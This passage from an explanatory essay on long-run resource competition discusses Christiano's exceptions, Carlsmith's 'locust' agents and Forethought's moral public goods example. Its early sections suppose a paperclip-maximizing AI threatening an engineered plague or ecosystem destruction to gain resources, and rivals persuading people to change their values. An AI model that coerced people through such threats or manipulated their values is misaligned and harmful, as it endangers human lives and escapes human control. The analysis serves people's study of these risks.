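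The theory is also less clear-cut when an agent can choose how much to use up. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty still favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another.

### Methods that people wouldn't want to copy

A rival may have a way of gathering resources that works well but that people would refuse to use. One of Christiano's exceptions is human fragility. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. People couldn't make the same threat back, though they might be able to threaten the power stations and computers the AI needs.

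An AI that serves people may also need them alive to tell it what they want. Christiano thinks storing some people to revive later would work as a last resort, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required this. Even if people survive, a rival could try to persuade them to want something else. They could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept such a life.

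Bargaining can favour a minority too. Christiano imagines agents with 1% of the resources threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99% can't copy this threat if they care about the world surviving.

People also want things in the present. If the rival invests everything in the long-term future and people invest only a tenth of what they have, people invest 9.9 units and the rival invests 1, so the rival's share of the total investment is about 9% instead of 1%. Christiano expects this to be a one-off advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savings.

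Scruples about how to gather resources could cause a more lasting disadvantage. Suppose people reject a cruel but efficient method, so their resources grow 1% a year more slowly than the rival's. Their lead of 99 to 1 would disappear in about 460 years. Christiano accepts that strong scruples of this kind would probably make the assumption false, unless the majority agreed to suppress anyone without them.

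Wei Dai gives an example of harm that would be hard to see. The most efficient way to gather resources might involve running enormous numbers of programs that can suffer. A rival might choose such a method because people would refuse to copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible. The answer depends partly on which programs can suffer, which nobody knows.

He expects most people's short-term preferences to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of this. He also points out that a large majority needn't copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something terrible. Stopping the minority seems to be a stronger protection than matching the minority's growth, but only while the majority is still large and can act together.

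### Locusts

Carlsmith is more worried about agents he calls *locusts*, which want to consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them. They might burn nearly all of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would consider this a waste, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

That difference makes locusts very hard to bargain with. Two ordinary rivals burning galaxies to outrun each other would both prefer to slow down, as in an arms race, so they have a reason to make an agreement and enforce it. Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they want to burn resources. They also have no reason to keep anything in a form they could convert later, which flexible influence requires.

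How much this helps locusts depends on the physics of space travel. If careful travellers already move at 99.9% of the speed of light, locusts can go only about 0.1% faster, though over a billion light years they would still arrive about a million years earlier. It also depends on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to attack. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says he is no expert on this and is surprised by how confident other people are.

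Nobody has shown that agents like this will exist. Carlsmith suggests that competition might gradually favour them, because an agent that values growth for its own sake may grow faster than one with other things to do. He adds that a world of locusts might not be worthless, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

He tentatively thinks the best futures would require somebody to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful. This might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, or restricting who can settle in space. He finds such powers frightening, because whoever held them could become a tyrant or prevent any further change. These protectors might then close off many of the options that people had hoped to keep open by gathering resources.

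### What the other owners do

How much people achieve with their share may depend on what others do with theirs, even if they gather it by acceptable means and lose nothing they care about. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with flourishing civilizations. She values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the civilizations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else.

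If each owner decides alone, all of them choose simulations. If they all agree to build civilizations, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a little instead of one galaxy of something she values a lot.

| What the owners do | Value to each owner |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes simulations of herself | 1,000 |
| Everyone builds civilizations | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else builds civilizations, but she makes simulations | 1,000,999 |

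The agreement makes the same matter and energy a thousand times as valuable to every owner. But each owner would do slightly better by breaking it while the others kept it. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all be back at 1,000.

Governments usually deal with this problem through taxes. Forethought had hoped advanced AI would let people solve it with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly difficult. An owner might even alter her own mind to stop valuing the civilizations, then refuse to pay for them.

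The gain also depends on how many owners there are. If there were only 500, the agreement would give each a value of 500, and they would do better to make simulations. So gathering resources for one person is quite different from gathering the same resources for a million people who can make binding agreements.

Forethought's result depends on people's preferences. In the example, twice as much of either good is twice as valuable. Someone who always spends a tenth of her wealth on shared causes, however much good it does, wouldn't spend more because of an agreement. Owners with no values in common would have nothing to agree on.

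If the owners want to make such an agreement, they may have to do it before the expansion of space separates their galaxies, because after that no owner could check whether the others had kept it.
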